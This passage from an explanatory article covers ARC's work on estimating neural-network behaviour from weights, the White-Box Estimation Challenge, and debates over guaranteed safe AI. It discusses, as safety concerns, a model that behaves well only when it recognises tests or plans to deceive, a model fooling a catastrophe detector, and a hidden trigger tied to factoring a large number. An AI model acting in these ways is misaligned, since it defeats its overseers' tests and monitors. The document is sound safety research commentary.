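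Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, the best version of their method achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach the same error, so their method is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and requires ε² to be of order 1/n² or smaller.

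The theorem averages the squared error over random draws of the weights, so it does not guarantee an accurate estimate for any single network. One network in a hundred could have a squared error nearly a hundred times the average. The theorem also does not specify the constant factors, so it guarantees nothing at a particular width.

### How well it worked

The team tested ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With four layers, they reached some levels of accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

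The method's main weakness is with deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. The comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. On actual hardware the method is often slower than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to unoptimised code.

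The results for rare events matter more for safety. The team replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that each output is 1 if a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the value exceeds 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probability fell to about one in 57 million.

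A developer could also train a network on such estimates. Ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event, but an estimate from the weights could account for it before it happens. In a small demonstration, the team trained a width-8 network this way to imitate a random width-16 network. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

Random weights are the most favourable case for a method that assumes no further structure, because training has not yet introduced any. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

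### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, invited outsiders to improve on these methods. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but AIcrowd said the best possible algorithms were expected to avoid sampling altogether.

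In the warm-up round, on networks 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep, the leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order method combined with small learned networks. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one contestant describes abandoning an estimator that worked from the weights for a refined sampler that scored 23 times better.

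A survey by another contestant, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), helps to explain this. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to an unstable 1.3 at 32. Each layer passes on errors in the estimated means at about full strength, so they accumulate, although errors from different layers partly cancel. Heuristic estimates therefore also have a compounding problem, though a milder one than proofs have. Several teams still found the calculation from the weights useful. One used it to identify neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, and reserved its samples for the rest.

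The survey covers only published methods, so it leaves out the leaders, who had published nothing. Their errors were about a hundred times smaller than those of the best published methods. AIcrowd also described the best methods before it finished re-running the entries on fresh networks.

Greater width offsets some of the loss. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a contestant compared a sampling-free method with sampling at equal compute. The table gives the sampling-free method's squared error divided by that of sampling, so values below 1 favour the sampling-free method.

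| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October 2026. It used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, dimensions the organisers chose partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. While it was open, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that third-order cumulant propagation was around tenth place on the public leaderboard. The method is evidently competitive on wide, fairly shallow networks, but because the organisers changed the dimensions in its favour, a good result there does not outweigh its defeat at 32 layers.

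That failure does not refute the matching sampling principle either, because the principle is only that a good estimator exists, and there may be one that nobody has found. But random networks were supposed to be the easy case, and ARC does not yet have a method that matches sampling on them at every depth.

### Trained networks

In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can matter a great deal, so a method that drops them may give badly wrong estimates. ARC suspects that an estimator could account for them if it received "advice" about which ones to track, updated at every step of training. By late 2025, the closest case ARC had worked on was a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. It reported substantial progress on this case but no full solution.

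AlgZoo is ARC's test set of small trained models, which AIcrowd's *problem setup* page describes as uninterpreted and having fewer than 1,500 parameters. Their tasks include finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In a discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026), his post announcing his return as executive director, Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Gabriel Wu's max-of-k estimator predicted a trained model's accuracy well, but he designed it by hand for that one task, and ARC wants a method that finds explanations automatically.

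A commenter replied that their own tool calculates the exact accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model from its weights. The code is private, so outsiders cannot check this. The reported accuracy also matches a sampled estimate to all six decimal places, although sampling noise would normally make the estimate differ slightly from an independent calculation. The tool may therefore have broken down the sampled results instead of predicting them.

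### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that the plan could work. He published his objections in 2025, and Christiano answered them in 2026.

Matolcsi mainly worries that some regularities have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American history, which no analysis of its weights will recover. Christiano replies that ARC now separates computation from data. In a purely computational system, such as two chess programs playing each other, he expects everything to have an explanation, including how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning. ARC previously thought it might have to accept such facts unexplained, but it would now do so only for facts about data from an unknown source. This gives ARC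 a clearer target and makes failure harder to excuse. But language models learn from real-world data, and another ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid the problem.

Matolcsi also thinks that deciding what to explain is intractable. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its computation rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. According to Christiano, ARC now plans to avoid this choice by finding a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would handle unstructured detail, capturing more of it when given more computation. This plan removes most of the problem of choosing, but Christiano agrees that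 having to explain so much makes it look much more ambitious. ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to model. Christiano proposes learning whatever helps to predict the network's training loss, because this should include everything the network could have learned about its environment.

The most serious objection for safety is that a search for explanations might accept a model's good behaviour as a brute fact, and so miss that the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. If the search can accept without further explanation that "Obama" follows "Barack", it might also accept that "the model behaves well whenever we test it". Christiano answers that ARC would prefer simple facts. A few parameters are enough to record that "Obama" follows "Barack", but a statement about how a particular model always behaves is about as complicated as the model itself. The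 search should therefore do better to derive the good behaviour from the model's internal workings, including any planning to deceive. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it. Christiano says ARC could do so fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it cannot do yet.

Matolcsi said he would change his mind to some extent if one method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. He would be "extremely impressed and surprised", and would then have hope for more realistic cases.

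### Christiano's odds

Christiano divides the plan into two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. Matolcsi is less sure and points to the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple heuristic argument for it.

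The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon it explains, so that a search for explanations during training could keep pace with the training. Christiano puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50". ARC's most ambitious goals include explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, and handling models trained on real-world data. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving these goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete, while Matolcsi puts the chance close to zero.

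Christiano still considers the work worthwhile because he thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 to 19.6 per cent. He also thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months if the plan is going to fail.

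## How the argument bears on guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers who think testing is too weak want proofs, though mostly not about networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI should have to give quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Its 17 authors include David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the physicist Max Tegmark, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

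The guaranteed safe AI paper came out in May 2024, and ARC published Hilton's post on 25 June. Hilton does not mention the paper or anyone who wrote it. Whether his argument applies to the paper's plan depends on what each side wants to prove.

The framework has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. For a machine that synthesises DNA, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, the specification would rule out sequences that could produce pathogens, and the verifier would check each requested sequence. Without a world model, a verifier could only enforce rules about which outputs may follow which inputs, not rules about the outputs'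 effects.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the assurance they give:

| Level | Assurance |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Standard tests that allow comparison between systems |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
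| 6 | A method that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

A sound bound is an upper limit that is provably never too low, given the stated assumptions. A proof that failure is impossible gives a bound of zero and counts as level 9. The paper says that strong guarantees require level 8 or above, but if nobody can find a proof, its formal definition also allows an estimate that converges on a correct bound as computation grows. Such an estimate is closer to level 6 or 7.

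### What each side wants to prove

Hilton objects to proofs about what a large network computes, but the main version of guaranteed safe AI does not need them. The AI proposes an output, such as a power grid schedule, and the verifier checks that the schedule keeps every power line within its limits. The check does not depend on how the AI found the schedule, so the AI can remain completely opaque.

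Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, had made a more radical proposal in 2023. They would replace neural networks in deployed systems, or in their most important parts, with ordinary software that people can verify. An AI could write this software directly, or interpretability tools could turn what a network has learned into code. Omohundro has since agreed that proofs about the weights of transformers are unlikely to be practical. He wants a simple "gatekeeper" to check a proof attached to each proposed action.

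As an alternative to their framework, Dalrymple and colleagues discuss proving that a learned policy, the rule by which an AI chooses its actions, is itself safe. They suspect that this will often be harder, because a policy can be more complex than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for instance, are simpler than any policy that plays chess well. They regard the question as empirical, but their doubts are similar to Hilton's.

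His objection does apply when a proof has to pass through a learned component. Some of the specifications in the paper use a neural network to recognise concepts that are hard to define, such as harm. Suppose a household robot must never cause a situation that such a network labels an injury. The robot's plan could lead to many situations, so the verifier has to bound the network's output over all of them, and any behaviour of the network left unexplained becomes an error term. Ladner and Althoff had this difficulty with GPT-2. A world model that is a trained simulator would raise the same problem.

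*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes how an opaque neural network could control a machine from moment to moment without a proof of how the network behaves in general. The network runs alongside a simpler, trusted controller. A verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks whether the trusted controller could still bring the machine back to safety. If not, the trusted controller takes over.

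Hilton's broader point, that it is hard to prove a lack of structure, could still make it hard to prove things about world models. One of his examples is a gas spreading across a room, and a detailed model of a city or a human body contains far more interactions. However, a gatekeeper can reject any plan that lacks a short proof and ask for another, while a developer who wants a proof about a particular network has to work with whatever network training produced.

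The drawback of this freedom is that the gatekeeper will reject some good plans. Ammann suggests that to guarantee a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and forbid the virus if any pair might let it in. This would be much easier than simulating a whole body, but she acknowledges that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

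### Sound bounds and heuristic estimates

A heuristic estimate can be too low because someone has missed a piece of structure or hidden it on purpose. A sound bound avoids this error but can be too high to be useful. In ARC's example of three one-in-a-million conditions, presuming independence gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the probability that all three hold. The separate probabilities alone guarantee only that this probability is at most 10⁻⁶, but that bound would still be true if the conditions had a hidden common trigger.

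Neither Hilton nor Dalrymple and colleagues place heuristic estimates on the scale of verifiers, so the placements here are inferred from the definitions. Heuristic estimates cannot reach level 9 because they are not bounds. Level 8 requires a known limit on what the verifier has missed, which heuristic estimates of trained networks do not yet have. Gabriel Wu's max-of-k estimator is perhaps closest to level 5, since it uses the model's internals but has no proof that it converges. ARC's theorem on wide random networks is nearer to levels 6 and 7, although it holds only on average over random weights.

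If ARC proved its matching sampling principle with explicit constants, its estimates would have a known average error after a finite amount of computation, much as level 8 requires. But the average would be over many contexts or training runs, so it would not limit the error for the network in question. The guarantee would also be too weak for very rare catastrophes. For an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the standard deviation is about 10⁻⁹, so an error of one per cent of that is 10⁻¹¹, ten million times the probability itself. ARC expects its estimators to do much better on networks with a lot of structure, but the principle does not guarantee it.

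### Checks by outsiders

People who do not trust each other can still agree that a proof is valid, because they can check it with a program that needs only a few hundred lines of code. They do not have to understand the proof or trust whoever found it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing. Ammann adds that cryptography could let a company prove a property of its system without revealing commercial secrets.

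By contrast, ARC says its explanations need not be verifiable. For example, a training algorithm might try a huge number of networks and keep one whose average output is unusual purely by chance. An algorithm that monitored the training could report the unusual average but would have no short proof of it, so the estimator would have to accept the report without checking it. ARC considered requiring the estimator to check such claims, but would then have to allow it more time by a factor equal to the size of the network, or about a billion times as long for a network with a billion parameters. ARC does not expect that to be feasible.

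ARC would instead rely on a guarantee that the algorithm that produces the explanations is accurate on average when it runs alongside training. That guarantee might be enough for a developer checking its own model. But a regulator or a rival country would have to supervise the training, or trust the developer to have run the right algorithm and reported the result unaltered.

Proofs do not entirely remove the need for trust. The parties still have to agree on the world model and the specification, and know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes to address the second problem with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

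### Errors in the world model

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof about a model of the world may not be true of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail, but they had no such guarantee against a defective transistor or for the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

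Biology is much harder to model. Dickson notes that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, agrees with Hilton that formally verifying the weights of large models is intractable. But he thinks a separate world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats to worry about and why.

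Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to allow for errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a plan of 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives a guarantee of 99.9 per cent, but an ε of one in a thousand gives only 37 per cent. The calculation is rigorous, but the guarantee depends on ε, which has to be estimated from evidence about how well the model fits the world. The approach therefore differs less from ARC's than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

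Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. If the model allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for some things that couldn't, any plan that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. Monitors can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup system when they differ.

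Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. Its designers modeled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But as she says, the simplification had no certified error bound. The robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove them sound.

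A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible, and said that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The monitoring objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. Feasibility is the harder question, and Ammann limits her claims accordingly. She thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not systems dominated by chaos or by individual people's choices.

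Omohundro replies that engineers already handle a complicated world by designing systems that simple models can describe. He says that under his and Tegmark's proposal for DNA synthesis machines, a biosafety board would draw up a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. He says critics misread this as a plan to have a computer work out whether a new sequence is dangerous. Proving that the machine keeps to the list is much easier, although safety then depends on the board's judgement.

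### ARC's own assumptions about the world

ARC does not need an explicit world model, but its catastrophe detector has to predict the consequences of an output to judge whether it will lead to disaster. ARC suggests building the detector from a group of AI systems that investigate each output carefully. This resembles level 2 on the paper's separate 0-to-7 scale for safety specifications, where a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language.

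ARC concedes that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. To address this, ARC proposes explaining why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, then flagging any case in which it reports none for an unusual reason. That would require good explanations of large trained networks, which ARC cannot yet produce.

ARC also has to specify a distribution of inputs. It suggests that a generative model could turn random numbers into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, but the estimate would then cover only the kinds of input that this model produces. ARC's training scheme adjusts the distribution to find inputs that cause catastrophes, which should help. But the distribution would still have to include inputs that nobody knows how to produce. ARC's example is a model that behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the factors of a particular very large number, which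 are too hard to compute.

So the objection applies to ARC as well. ARC can leave the definition of harm to a trained judge, which is easier than writing it out in mathematics. But the assumptions are then harder for outsiders to examine and challenge than they would be in a written world model.

### Verified software

Since 2024, advocates of guaranteed safe AI have turned more towards software. Dalrymple had been leading Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme to develop the approach. In an interview with ARIA (2025), he said he had abandoned selecting a team for its machine-learning strand. He also wanted to broaden the tool-building strand from the control of physical systems to "mathematical assurance and auditability", including the verification of software and hardware.

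ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI and says the programme will apply its tools to cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become technical advisor. The programme's new plan, *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, describes an open-source toolkit that "fleets of AI agents" would use to produce formally verified products. In the interview, Dalrymple still supported proofs and was widening their use. The change also moves the programme towards software, where the world-model objection is weakest, since Dickson accepts that proofs about software work.

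Tegmark has taken a similar approach, which he calls "vericoding". A person writes a formal specification, and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

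Tegmark would use powerful networks to discover algorithms, then deploy only the verified code. Hilton's objection does not apply to this plan, because the AI would have to prove only that the code meets the specification, not that it reproduces what the network does. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to put a larger share of their knowledge into code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software will ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

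Ammann says that software verification was hard to do on a large scale before AI could help, because successes such as seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, took so much human labour. She also reports that language models trained with feedback from proof assistants, which check proofs automatically, had raised their success rate on miniF2F, a test of automated theorem proving, from 26 to 63 per cent within a year.

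Together with Tegmark's results, this strengthens the case for guaranteed safe AI, because Dalrymple and colleagues were counting on AI to do much of the specialist labour. Proofs that take less work would also make it more realistic to build verified gatekeepers and to secure the computers that run AI systems.

Hilton's claim is about large neural networks, so progress of this kind does not refute it. Programmers write software in parts, each with a purpose, and an AI that cannot prove something about a part can rewrite that part. A network's weights, however, come from training, and there may be no short, tight proof about them. An AI could prove that the program that runs a language model never crashes, but the proof would not show what the model will write, because that depends on the weights.

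Verified software can still limit what a network is able to do, for example by blocking its access to other computers. But it offers little protection when the danger is what the network tells people. Ammann does not consider guaranteed safe AI a promising approach for chatbots, because she thinks formally specifying a safe conversation is intractable.
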